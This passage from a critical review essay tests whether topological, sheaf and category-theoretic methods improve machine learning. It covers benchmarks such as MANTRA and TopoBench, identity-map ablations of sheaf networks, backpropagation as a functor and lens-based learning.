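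The gain was far smaller on ordinary chemistry benchmarks. When predicting a property of molecules from the ZINC collection, the new network had an average error of 0.060, while the best graph network in the comparison had 0.063. The new network's much greater topological ability made little difference, probably because the task requires little topology. Its running time also grows faster than the size of the data, which makes the method impractical for large objects.

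*MANTRA* (Ballester, Röell and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing networks learn topology in practice. It assembled about 43,000 surfaces and 250,000 three-dimensional spaces, each made of triangles or tetrahedra on at most ten points. Two different surfaces can have the same graph of points and edges, so the higher-order structure carries information that the graph lacks. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, graph networks averaged 0.47 at naming the type of surface, while higher-order networks averaged 0.69 and the best of them reached 0.91. For predicting whether a surface is orientable, the averages were 0.50 and 0.56. The higher-order networks did worse at counting a surface's connected components, although the answer is always one because every surface in the collection is connected. They averaged 73% on this task, while the graph networks always got it right.

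Ballester and colleagues then cut every triangle of the test surfaces into smaller ones. A sphere made of smaller triangles is still a sphere, so a network that had learned topology would give the same answers. On the surfaces used for this test, the higher-order networks' average score for naming the type of surface fell from 0.66 to 0.60. Papamarkou and colleagues had listed insensitivity to such changes as one of four practical advantages of topological deep learning. The networks were trained for only six passes through the data, with little tuning, so better training might raise the scores. But training cannot remove the limits that Eitan and colleagues proved for the networks they analysed.

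### Lifting

Most benchmarks in this field are ordinary graphs with no higher-order structure. Researchers "lift" them into higher-order form, for instance by filling in a triangle wherever three nodes all have edges between them. Another method puts a triangle wherever three nodes share a neighbour, and the two methods can give different shapes from the same graph. Rieck (2026), in *Have Graph — Will Lift?*, complains that researchers rely on lifting because native higher-order data is scarce, and that lifting can hide whether the higher-order information matters. Rieck works in this field himself and co-wrote both the MANTRA paper and the position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues.

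A lifting recipe that uses only the graph can't add information that the graph lacked. It may make some of the graph's information easier for a network to use, or it may just give the network more parameters. An ablation would distinguish these two cases, but Rieck finds that such ablations are often missing, and asks researchers always to report results without lifting as well. He also cites evidence that even the graph hardly matters on many standard data sets, because networks can do better when all the edges are deleted or randomly rewired. Rewiring takes little effort, and a researcher can use it to test whether the data has the right structure before designing a new network.

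Rieck concludes from the MANTRA experiments that current topological networks are "not making use of the inherent topology of the data". To fix this, he proposes publishing datasets in which the higher-order structure is crucial to the task, along with the scores of simple baselines.

*TopoBench*, by other advocates (Telyatnikov, Bernardez and colleagues, 2024), is more optimistic. It compared networks on 22 data sets and found that higher-order networks did best on 15 and graph networks on six, with one tie. Telyatnikov and colleagues used a single fixed recipe for each type of lifting, so they suspect that higher-order networks could do better still. These results are evidence for lifting, but the baselines were weak. Only three of the twelve networks were ordinary graph networks, all of them basic, so the higher-order side had more chances to produce a winner. On ZINC, the best of the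 three, GIN, had an error of 0.57, while the best higher-order network had 0.34. Yet Eitan and colleagues list an error of 0.163 for GIN. The set-ups may differ, but a gap that large suggests that the result depends heavily on how well researchers prepare the baseline.

Papamarkou and colleagues list the scarcity of higher-order data as an open problem and acknowledge that topological networks aren't yet widely used in real applications. They may do well once people collect the right data, but so far the field has produced many more designs than problems that need them.

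### Language models

Alignment researchers who use topology will probably apply it to the inside of a language model, where nobody knows in advance whether there are loops or cavities worth finding. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) tested topology on a simple task, deciding whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. The test used BERT, an older language model with 144 attention heads, each of which computes how strongly every word in a sentence draws on every other. AlMarri turned each head's attention into distances between words, computed the component bars, and gave ten summary numbers per head to a simple classifier. The baseline used four plain statistics per head, such as how evenly a word spreads its attention.

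On sentences from unfamiliar sources, the topological features scored 0.438, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The plain statistics scored 0.508, and BERT's own classifier scored 0.545. On sentences from familiar sources, the plain statistics beat both the topological features and BERT's classifier. The plain statistics' lead over topology on unfamiliar sources is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, but there is no sign that topology helped.

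Component bars also do poorly on the restatement test. Their lengths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. In the square, these are three sides of length 1. Computer scientists have had fast algorithms for finding these trees since the 1950s, so a study that uses only component bars could omit the word "homology" and lose nothing. AlMarri also shows that the bars discard part of the information about which word attends to which, because the construction averages the two directions. The plain statistics include a measure of the asymmetry between those directions, though AlMarri does not claim that this explains the gap.

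The study covers one data set and one model, and leaves out loops. Earlier researchers had improved classification on this kind of task by using richer topological features of attention, some of which keep its direction. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) does include loops. It studies how well a network's internal representations predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data, using persistent homology as a baseline. Persistent homology often missed finer geometric differences that depend on how strongly points are connected.

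The most positive recent result is in *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tries to detect questions that have no single right answer because they are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. It treats the activations for a question's words, at one layer of the model, as a cloud of points, and summarises the cloud's component bars with three numbers and its loop bars with four. Averaged over eight openly available models, the score for spotting such questions was 78.6 out of 100 with these seven numbers, compared with 75.5 for the strongest baselines. The score for sorting questions into nine types was 39.4, compared with 36.6.

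Gains of about three points with only seven numbers are respectable, but before crediting topology, we would want to compare them with the gains from seven plain numbers, such as the question's length and the average distance between its points. Longer questions have more points and so more opportunities for loops, so some of the bars may partly measure length. Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of their numbers separate clear questions from ambiguous ones, but the proof assumes that ambiguous questions produce clouds with widely separated groups or large loops. The fit test is whether that assumption holds, which only experiments can show.

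They also use the seven numbers to change what the model does. For each new question, they find topologically similar questions that the model handled well and others that it answered too readily. They then add the difference between the two groups' average activations to the model's own. Across four combinations of data set and model, the share of responses in which the model suitably held back from a direct answer rose from 27% to 51%. The adjustment is ordinary linear algebra, much like adding a refusal direction, and they use topology only to select the examples. A fair test of topology's contribution would be to select the examples by the plain distance between average activations instead.

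## Sheaf neural networks and whether the added structure does any work

A basic graph network repeatedly mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. This helps if neighbours tend to belong to the same class, as friends with shared interests do. Sheaf neural networks are meant to handle heterophilous graphs, where neighbours usually belong to different classes, as when fraudsters send money to honest customers.

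A sheaf on a graph attaches a vector space to every node and every edge, and a linear map, called a restriction map, from each node's space to the space of each edge it touches. *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2022) explains these maps with an analogy from the study of opinions. Each node is a person, the vector at the node is their private opinion, and a restriction map determines how they express it to a particular neighbour. Two neighbours agree if their public statements match, even if their private opinions differ.

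The sheaf Laplacian adds up the public disagreements around each node. If $x_v$ is the vector at node $v$, and $F_{v,e}$ is the restriction map from $v$ to the edge $e$, then

$$(L_F x)_v = \sum_{e=\{v,u\}} F_{v,e}^{\top}\big(F_{v,e}\,x_v - F_{u,e}\,x_u\big).$$

The bracket is the disagreement on the edge, and the transposed map carries it back to the node. In diffusion, every node repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the total from its vector until no disagreement is left. If each space is one-dimensional and every map is multiplication by 1, the operator is the ordinary graph Laplacian, and diffusion follows the same process as the spread of heat.

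### Diffusion along one edge

If two nodes joined by an edge start with values 1 and 0, their disagreement is 1. One step of ordinary diffusion with a step size of 0.1 therefore moves the first node to 0.9 and the second to 0.1. As diffusion continues, the sum of the two values stays constant and both converge to 0.5, so the values no longer distinguish the nodes.

Now let the restriction maps be +1 for the first node and −1 for the second. The disagreement is again 1, but both values go down by 0.1, to 0.9 and −0.1, so the difference between them doesn't change. The process stops when the maps' outputs match, at (0.5, −0.5), so unlike neighbours keep different values.

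### The argument that sheaves cure oversmoothing

Oversmoothing is the tendency of deep graph networks to make all nodes look alike. *On the Sheafification of Higher-Order Message Passing* (Hume and Liò, 2025) traces the idea to ordinary diffusion. A layer of the standard graph convolutional network reduces to one diffusion step when its learned weights and a few other details are removed. On a connected graph, repeated steps bring all nodes to the same value exponentially fast.

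Bodnar and colleagues proved that the choice of sheaf determines which classes diffusion can separate in the long run. Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size and every edge runs from one class to the other. Ordinary diffusion can't separate the classes, whatever the starting values, even with adjustable positive weights on the edges. But if the restriction maps are negative for nodes of one class and positive for nodes of the other, the two classes end up with values of opposite sign, just as in the one-edge example. With three or more classes, each node needs a vector with more than one dimension. Bodnar and colleagues conclude that any node-classification task can be reduced to diffusion with the right sheaf.

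The theorems are correct, but applying them to a real network takes several premises:

- Diffusion runs for an infinite time. Bodnar and colleagues argue that convergence is fast enough for the result to matter in networks with few layers.
- The network has the right sheaf. In the two-class proof, the signs of the maps come from the classes of the nodes, which are what the network is supposed to predict. A large enough network can represent any sheaf if the node features are varied enough, but this does not guarantee that training will find a good one.
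- The starting values are not among a few bad ones. In the one-edge example, two nodes that both start at 1 end at (0, 0).
- The process is linear and the sheaf stays fixed. The actual network has learned weights and a nonlinear rule, and computes new restriction maps at each layer from the features of the two nodes.

The argument also concerns separating the nodes of a given graph, and Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address how well a network generalises. Another premise is that ordinary networks do badly on heterophilous graphs because they oversmooth. A network can avoid oversmoothing in simpler ways, such as a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that each node keeps some of its old values.

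In the first experiments, on an artificial graph of the two-class type, the network learned negative products of maps on every edge, as it should according to the theory. Sheaf networks were also among the top three methods on eight of nine standard data sets. On Texas, a set of university web pages joined by links, the best sheaf network classified 86% of pages correctly and the graph convolutional network only 55%. However, a plain neural network that did not use the links scored 81%.

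### Fixing every map to the identity

A formalism passes the work test if results get worse when researchers replace the formal structure with its simplest case and tune both versions equally. In the simplest sheaf, every restriction map is the identity, which leaves each vector unchanged. *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians* (Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues, March 2026) made this comparison. Pietro Liò co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 one, so the test came from inside the field.

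They used five of the heterophilous data sets on which strong results had made sheaf networks well known. Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell are sets of university web pages. Chameleon and Squirrel are sets of Wikipedia articles, which the network must classify by how many readers they get. The table gives each sheaf network's accuracy minus that of the identity network, in percentage points. The last row is the standard deviation of the identity network's score.

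| Sheaf network | Texas | Wisconsin | Cornell | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (best of three types of map) | −2.06 | +0.59 | +0.54 | +1.33 | +3.07 |
| Maps computed before training | −1.85 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −2.14 | −8.08 |
| Rotation-invariant | −0.12 | −0.78 | 0.00 | −0.77 | +0.03 |
| Joint diffusion of maps and values | −0.64 | +0.40 | −0.54 | −0.90 | −1.99 |
| Wave equation | −0.98 | +0.20 | −9.46 | −4.50 | −3.16 |
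| Nonlinear diffusion | −0.44 | +0.59 | +1.35 | −0.81 | +1.35 |
| Directed | +0.64 | +1.38 | +1.89 | – | – |
| Cooperative | −0.71 | +1.18 | −4.33 | – | – |
| *Spread of the identity network* | *4.05* | *3.83* | *5.38* | *1.71* | *2.28* |

Of the 36 differences, 30 are smaller than the spread. Five of the other six favour the identity network. The sixth favours a learned sheaf, with the original network ahead by 3.07 points on Squirrel.

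The comparison probably favors the identity network, because Hernandez Caralt and colleagues chose that network's settings themselves but took the other scores from earlier papers. A difference smaller than the spread across data splits also doesn't prove that two networks perform equally well, because an average over several splits varies less than the result on a single split. On Squirrel and Chameleon, the identity network used a setting that alters the products of the maps, so it was not strictly the simplest case, although its maps were still fixed and not learned.

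Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. The identity network, which is almost an ordinary graph network, scored 88% on Texas, where the graph convolutional network in the 2022 comparison had scored 55%. Nearly all of that gap must come from something other than learned restriction maps, such as residual connections or better tuning. *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) had already listed a lack of tuning among the main faults of research on these graphs.

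Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also checked whether trained networks behave as the diffusion theory predicts. They used the Rayleigh quotient,

$$R_{\Delta}(x) = \frac{x^{\top}\Delta x}{x^{\top}x},$$

which divides the total disagreement between neighbours by the overall size of the values. Here $\Delta$ can be the sheaf Laplacian or the ordinary one. At the end of the one-edge example, where the values are (0.5, −0.5), the quotient is 0 by the sheaf's maps and 2 by the ordinary ones. If trained sheaf networks worked this way, disagreement measured by the learned maps would fall towards zero from layer to layer while ordinary disagreement stayed high. In identity networks, ordinary disagreement would fall to zero.

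Neither prediction held. In the trained sheaf networks, disagreement was generally higher when measured with the learned maps than with the ordinary ones, the reverse of what was predicted. The identity networks did not seem to oversmooth more than the others. One could object that the identity networks had at most five layers and the theorems are about infinitely many, but the theory was supposed to explain the scores of these shallow networks.

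The identity network's success has a simpler explanation. Suppose student pages link mostly to course pages, and course pages mostly to staff pages. A page's neighbours then differ from it in class, but the mix of classes among them still indicates the page's class, and an ordinary network can learn to use it. By a published measure of this property, all five data sets have this harmless type of heterophily, so they were also a poor fit for a method designed to help networks handle the harmful type.

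### Flawed data sets and better controls

Squirrel, the one data set where a learned sheaf had a clear lead, is full of duplicates. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found that 2,978 of its 5,201 nodes are duplicates, as are more than half of Chameleon's. In one group, 48 Squirrel articles have exactly the same monthly traffic and the same 15 neighbours. Since copies of the same article appear in both the training and the test data, a network can get the answer by recognising the neighbourhood. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates from Squirrel, the method that had been best fell to tenth place. The sheaf network's lead may therefore come from recognising duplicates better than other networks did.

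The web-page sets have a different problem, their small size. Texas has 183 pages, and one of its five classes contains a single page. A test set with a fifth of the pages has about 37, so a single page changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, more than any difference in the Texas column above. Researchers knew all this by early 2023, but the old data sets are still in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses the original Squirrel and Chameleon for its main results because they are standard, and reports results on the cleaned versions in an appendix.

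Platonov and colleagues collected five larger heterophilous data sets to replace the old ones. They compared ordinary graph networks with eight methods designed for heterophily, but did not test sheaf networks. The ordinary networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places. The most useful trick was to keep a node's own numbers separate from the average of its neighbours' numbers.

Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, ran the work test for sheaves on these newer data sets, with much better controls. Liu trained a deep version of sheaf diffusion and seven simplified versions of it from scratch on the same splits, choosing the learning rate for each from the same four values. Besides the version with identity maps, the controls included one in which all edges in a layer shared a single pair of learned maps, and one that computed a separate pair for each edge but randomly reassigned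 the pairs among the edges on every pass. The scores for the first two data sets are accuracies. For the others, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data set | Learned maps | Identity | One shared pair | Randomly dealt maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.845 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.478 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.476 |
| Questions | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.775 |
| Tolokers | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
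| Minesweeper | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.926 |

The learned maps clearly help on Roman-Empire, a graph whose nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article and whose edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically connected. The task is to name each word's grammatical role. The full network beat the strongest of the seven controls, a version with simpler learned maps, by 2.9 points. The grammatical roles of the two connected words explain about half of the variation among the maps. This makes sense, since it is plausible that the network should process a message to a verb differently depending on whether it comes from the verb's subject or its object.

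On Amazon-Ratings and Questions, the network with identity maps did noticeably worse than the full network, so a researcher who had tried only that control would have credited the sheaf. But maps assigned to edges at random did about as well as maps on their proper edges. Having many different maps seems to help there, but it doesn't matter which edge gets which map, even though a sheaf is supposed to describe particular edges. On Minesweeper, the best version used one pair of maps per layer, shared across all edges, with 1,024 map parameters instead of 132,096.

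Liu's experiments also show that an ablation can mislead if researchers don't retrain the network. Replacing the maps of a trained Minesweeper network with the identity lowered its score by 0.371, to not much above guessing. Yet a network trained with identity maps from the start did slightly better than the full one. The rest of a network adjusts to a part during training, so the trained network can depend heavily on that part even if it could have learned the task without it.

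The success on Roman-Empire has limits too. With the original form of sheaf diffusion at its usual learning rate, identity maps plus some ordinary extra layers beat learned maps on all ten splits. The best ordinary network in Platonov and colleagues' experiments scored 88.75% on Roman-Empire, about four points above Liu's sheaf network. The set-ups differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that labelling the words doesn't require a sheaf.

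### 1,890 runs

All the tests so far involve a single graph, in which the network sees some labels and predicts the rest. In *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (August 2026) moved to tasks where the network must handle graphs it has never seen, such as new molecules. They completed 1,890 training runs on 14 data sets, varying the type of restriction map, the dimension of the vectors and the way messages spread. They also removed ordinary components of modern graph networks, such as residual connections, one at a time or all at once.

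To pool the data sets, Fiorini and colleagues ranked the runs within each one and calculated how much of the variation in rank each choice explained. The ordinary components explained 26.7%, and the sheaf-specific choices together explained 21.1%. Among these, the type of restriction map explained the most, at 12.2%, followed by the dimension of the vectors at 8.5%. The way messages spread, the subject of several papers in this field, explained 0.2%.

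The 12.2% is consistent with the identity experiment, because the benchmark only compared types of learned map with each other and had no identity condition. Unrestricted maps did best and orthogonal maps, which can rotate a vector but not shrink it, did worst. This may only show that orthogonal maps hurt performance, since a node can't use them to reduce the influence of an unhelpful neighbour. The ranking also conflicts with the 2022 results, in which orthogonal maps did best overall. The percentages depend on which options the researchers included, and one of those options, removing every ordinary component at once, is drastic. Each of these runs used a single random seed and a shortened training schedule.

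The practical advice depends less on such details. One fixed sheaf design, with only the ordinary components tuned for each data set, had an average rank score of 0.991, compared with 1 for choosing the best sheaf design for each. Fiorini and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on the ordinary components. They then fully trained the most promising networks, with five seeds each, but none matched the strongest published methods on any of the 14 data sets. The shortfall averaged 1.4% on four data sets and 30% on the four worst. On the ZINC molecules, the best sheaf network had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.057 for the best rival. They copied the rivals' scores from earlier work, but used the same training pipeline and matched the number of parameters.

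### Tasks that might need a sheaf

Defenders of sheaf networks can reply that the networks haven't yet been tested on the tasks that suit them. Ribeiro, Tenório and colleagues (2025) study long-range tasks, where information has to cross many edges without getting lost, in *Cooperative Sheaf Neural Networks*. They prove that in standard sheaf diffusion a node can't ignore its neighbours without also ceasing to send them information, and they fix this by giving each edge two directions. Their network handled artificial long-range problems well and typically beat earlier sheaf networks on real ones. It had no clear advantage on the web-page data in the identity experiment, but those data don't test long-range communication.

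Hume and Liò expect sheaves to matter more on higher-order data, where the default form of diffusion makes an assumption much less natural than "neighbours are alike" and so leaves more for a sheaf to correct. They may be right, but this is hard to check because there are few real higher-order data sets. Their supporting theorems also concern the limit of infinite diffusion, which described trained networks poorly on ordinary graphs.

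Another reply is that the learned sheaves were not good enough. Dönmez, Mosig and colleagues (2026), in *Oversmoothing as Representation Degeneracy in Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, suggest that training may drift towards sheaves that contain a copy of the trivial one, and add a penalty to discourage this. When they started the network in a collapsed state on an artificial task with twelve classes, the penalty raised test accuracy from 29% to 77%, though they say they haven't shown that removing trivial parts caused the gain. *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026), which introduced the network that Liu tested, departs further from the theory. It replaces the sheaf Laplacian, because the signal fades in deep networks, with a related operator that adds up the neighbours' messages instead of their disagreements.

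Liu's paper contains a small example of a task that does need restriction maps. Eight neighbours carry the same yes-or-no signal, each in its own coordinates, rotated relative to the others. When the rotations are spread evenly around a full circle, averaging the signals cancels them out. Identity maps do no better than guessing, while learned maps, which can undo the rotations, reach 99.8% accuracy. But when the rotations cover only three-quarters of the circle, a retrained identity network reaches 98.3%. A funder could ask applicants whether their data contains similarly rotated signals, and how much a plain average would lose. The identity control now takes little effort to run, since *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026), a software library for sheaf networks, includes the identity sheaf as a ready-made layer alongside the learned ones.

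Researchers have also begun to apply sheaves to the internals of language models. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) tests whether the added structure helps on a fact-retrieval task with eight models. Replacing the restriction maps derived from the data with the identity lowered the score by at most a few points, 4.1 on average. The next step, which picks out the directions of least disagreement, mattered far more, as the identity version beat a version without that step by 47 points. But with identity maps, this step is a standard eigenvector calculation that can be described without sheaves.

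## Category-theoretic machine learning and whether a common language adds anything

Category theory describes how processes connect. Almost anything made of parts has that kind of structure, so the fit test can rarely rule category theory out, whereas it can rule out persistent homology or sheaves when a data set lacks the structure they describe. Advocates of category theory mainly offer machine learning a common language, so the restatement test is the most relevant one here.

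### Chess as a category

A category consists of objects, morphisms (arrows from one object to another) and a rule for composing morphisms. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026) uses chess as an example, with legal positions as objects and possible moves as morphisms. If we also count sequences of moves as morphisms, a sequence from position A to B and one from B to C compose into a sequence from A to C. Every object also needs an identity morphism that changes nothing, which here is the empty sequence, and the way a chain of morphisms is grouped must not affect the result of composing them.

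A functor maps one category to another in a way that preserves composition. Counting moves is a functor, because three moves followed by five always make eight. (The target category has one object, and its morphisms are numbers, which compose by addition.) Counting the pieces that end up on a new square is not a functor, because a knight that goes out in the first half of a sequence and comes back in the second adds one to the count for each half but nothing to the count for the whole.

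### Backpropagation as a functor

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these rates. For example, doubling $x = 3$ ($y = 2x$) and then squaring the result ($z = y^2$) gives $y = 6$ and $z = 36$. Backpropagation then works backwards from $z$. Here $z$ changes $2y = 12$ times as fast as $y$, and $y$ changes twice as fast as $x$, so by the chain rule from school calculus, $z$ changes 24 times as fast as $x$.

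*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) describes what a learning component needs so that it can be joined to others. It needs parameters, a function that computes its output, and a rule for updating the parameters when the output is wrong. But when two components are joined, the training data give only the desired final output, so the earlier component has no target. The paper therefore adds a request function, which uses the desired output to compute what input would have been better.

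Suppose the desired value of $z$ is 35 and the error is half the squared difference. The request from the squaring step is its current input minus the derivative of the error, or 6 − 12 = −6. The doubling step then treats −6 as its own desired output. The derivative of its error is (6 + 6) × 2 = 24, which agrees with the chain rule. (As a replacement for 6, the value −6 is useless, since its square is also 36. The request has the right direction but not always a sensible size.)

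Fong and colleagues prove that, for a fixed step size and a suitable error function, gradient descent is a functor. This means that joining two functions and then turning the result into a learning component gives the same parameter updates as turning each function into a component and then joining the components. They write that the proof amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial in this setting.

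They list three consequences. The first is that people can train the parts of a network separately, which they acknowledge is partly well known. The second is that backpropagation works for any differentiable function with parameters, which general-purpose software such as TensorFlow already relied on. The third seemed newer. Backpropagation works well if a particular derivative of the error function is invertible. However, cross-entropy, a common error function, fails this condition at the extreme values 0 and 1, yet it often leads to faster learning than the squared error, which satisfies it.

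A later account did without the condition. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, built the theory from lenses, and extended it in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024). A lens is a pair of functions. The forward part $f$ turns an input into an output, and the backward part $f^*$ takes the original input and a change at the output, and returns a change at the input. For doubling, $f(x) = 2x$ and $f^*(x, y') = 2y'$. For squaring, $g(y) = y^2$ and $g^*(y, z') = 2yz'$. The backward part of the combined lens is

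$$(x, z') \mapsto f^*\big(x,\, g^*(f(x), z')\big).$$

At $x = 3$ and $z' = 1$, the inner function gives 12 and the outer one gives 24. If the 2 in the doubling step is an adjustable weight, the backward part also returns a change for that weight, 12 × 3 = 36, and the lens becomes a parametric lens.

Lenses pass derivatives backwards directly, without reconstructing a desired input, so the derivative no longer needs to be invertible. Cruttwell and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper did not justify the invertibility condition and that the condition plays no part in machine learning practice. They also correct a small error in the 2017 theorem. The invertibility condition was the one consequence that looked like new advice, and it was a by-product of how Fong and colleagues had set up the formalism.

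Loss functions, learning rates and optimisers such as Adam also fit the definition of a lens, so the account covers more than the chain rule. In places the notation is convenient. The optimiser Nesterov momentum, for example, computes derivatives slightly ahead of the current parameters. Programmers usually add this look-ahead as a special case, but in a lens it is the forward part.

The account also extends to Boolean circuits, where ordinary calculus doesn't apply because the only values are 0 and 1. An engineer could use the method without having heard of categories, by writing each gate as a polynomial in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 and differentiating as usual. For example, AND is $xy$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $y$, which is right because flipping $x$ changes the output exactly when $y$ is 1. But Wilson and Zanasi, who explored this kind of learning in 2020, took a categorical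 approach, so the formalism probably contributed to the discovery.

Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small Python library in which users build a network by composing lenses. A network built this way classified the MNIST digits about as accurately as the same network in Keras, a mainstream library. This is evidence that the code is correct, but it gives Keras users no reason to switch.

### A theory of all architectures

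The most ambitious claim is about architectures, the designs of networks. *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) observes that people describe a network either by the constraints it should satisfy or by the operations it carries out. It argues that one theory, drawn from category theory, can describe both.

The central notion is equivariance, which means that a function and an operation can be applied in either order with the same result. In an image network, for example, shifting the picture and then applying a layer should give the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. For linear layers on a grid, this requirement leads to convolution, the standard design for images. Geometric deep learning, an earlier theory, derives many designs this way, but only from reversible operations such as shifts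 and rotations.

Gavranović and colleagues also allow operations that nobody can undo, such as putting an item $h$ at the front of a list $t$. The constraint on a function $f$ then becomes

$$f(h, t) = r\big(h, f(t)\big).$$

Addition satisfies it, since the sum of 3, 4 and 5 is 3 plus the sum of 4 and 5. If $r$ is a small neural network with the same weights at every step, then $f$ is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. The table lists the main results that the theory recovers, each with a version that uses no category theory.

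| What the theory recovers | Plain version |
|---|---|
| Equivariant layers, including convolution and graph networks | Changing the input in a certain way changes the output in a matching way |
| Recurrent networks | Combine each item of a list with the result so far, using the same small network |
| Recursive networks | Do the same for the two branches at each fork of a tree |
| Networks that behave like automata | From the current state and an input, compute an output and the next state |
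| Weight tying | Use one set of parameters in several places |

All of these designs already existed. Geometric deep learning had covered the equivariant layers, and Gavranović and colleagues credit Olah with first suggesting the link between networks and operations on lists and trees, which he described in 2015 in the language of functional programming. They hope their theory will also provide formal criteria for when weight tying is correct. The theory represents weight tying by a map that copies parameters, and they prove that the relevant structures always come with such a map. But building a network with tied weights requires only the plain version. A team could build everything in the left-hand column from the right-hand one, so the theory only gives these designs new names.

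A common language could still be useful if the common pattern leads to new designs. Gavranović and colleagues suggest networks that learn only well-typed functions or verifiably correct arguments, and eventually "verifiable AI". Their main text contains no experiments, so the evidence has to come from what people have derived since.

### Results since 2024

Some of the new results are universal approximation theorems, which guarantee that a certain kind of network can approximate any continuous function that respects a given structure as closely as desired. Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, proves one in a general categorical setting and derives versions for groups, ordered sets, graphs and sheaves. Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, draws its main motivation from the 2024 theory and proves another for networks with a single hidden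 layer. Covering many cases with one proof has the modest benefit of saving mathematicians some work. But, as with the sheaf theorems, training may not find the parameters that the proof shows to exist.

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) comes closest to offering a new architecture with a measured gain. Its networks draw loops on a surface from written instructions. On a torus, the letter *a* could stand for going once around the ring and *b* for going once through the hole, so *aab* means going around the ring twice and then through the hole once. The architecture uses a separate small network to draw the piece for each letter, then joins the pieces end to end. This makes it a functor by construction, because the drawing for two words joined together is always the two words' drawings joined together. Such networks outperformed alternatives without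 this property by a factor of two to ten.

On the Klein bottle, going along *b*, around *a* and back along *b* amounts to going around *a* in reverse. A network that only joins pieces can't account for this. Sargsyan added a learned deformation between the two loops, which closed a 46% error gap on the words where the relation matters.

The gains look real, but the method is easy to describe in plain terms. The designer trains one network per letter, appends the outputs, and, where two words should mean the same thing, trains another network to deform one loop into the other. In the code, composition is plain list-append and involves no learning. The designer must also know the task's rules in advance, which is easy for a torus and much harder for, say, English.

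Sargsyan also proves that self-attention, the central mechanism in language models, can't satisfy both requirements of the theory exactly, whatever its parameters. Roughly, attention computes different numbers for *ab* and *ba* even when the two mean the same. An impossibility result can be valuable, but a language model only has to satisfy these equations approximately, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

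Other work is still at the proposal stage. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) describes a way to derive networks from logical theories. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) uses functors to classify the new ways a sentence can combine familiar parts, and proposes the resulting operations as "candidate inductive biases" for future models. Nearly three years after the position paper, the results are modest for a theory of all architectures, though three years is not long for a theory this general.

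### Symbolica

The position paper had a much faster effect on funding. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) recounts that George Morgan founded the company Symbolica after leaving Tesla, and that the investor Vinod Khosla provided $2 million in seed money. Morgan began with an approach based on hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes. The position paper came next, and its first two authors worked at Symbolica. According to Baez, Khosla liked the new direction and invested $30 million more, and Morgan hired more category theorists. But Morgan still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, and after continued disagreements he fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing it publicly.

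The story is some evidence that a unifying theory can attract a large investment before anyone has shown that it improves a network. It is not evidence that the mathematics failed, because Baez attributes the split to a disagreement about direction and mentions no experiment that went against either side. He was also not at the company, and he describes many of the category theorists now working in AI as friends. The $30 million reflects what an investor expected, so it isn't evidence in favour of the mathematics either.

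### Diagrams that count data transfers

The strongest reply to these objections is that category theory is useful in software, where people have to combine parts that others built. In machine learning, the best candidate for such a use is speeding up computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks. These chips often spend more time moving numbers between slow and fast memory than calculating with them. FlashAttention, released in 2022, computes attention piece by piece in fast memory. It gives the same result as the standard PyTorch version with about six times the throughput, but it appeared five years after attention.

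Abbott and Zardini (2024), in *FlashAttention on a Napkin*, present diagrams from which one can derive such methods. Each wire stands for one axis of a table of numbers, and its colour indicates which memory holds the data. Suppose an operation applies the same $w$ weights to each of $a$ rows, with $x$ numbers going in and $y$ coming out per row. If the chip handles $g$ rows at a time, it has to load the weights $a/g$ times, and the total number of values moved is

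$$H = a(x + y) + \frac{aw}{g}.$$

With 10,000 weights and 1,000 rows, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, handling 100 rows at a time instead of one reduces the number of values moved from 10.2 million to 300,000. Fast memory limits $g$, the number of rows handled at a time.

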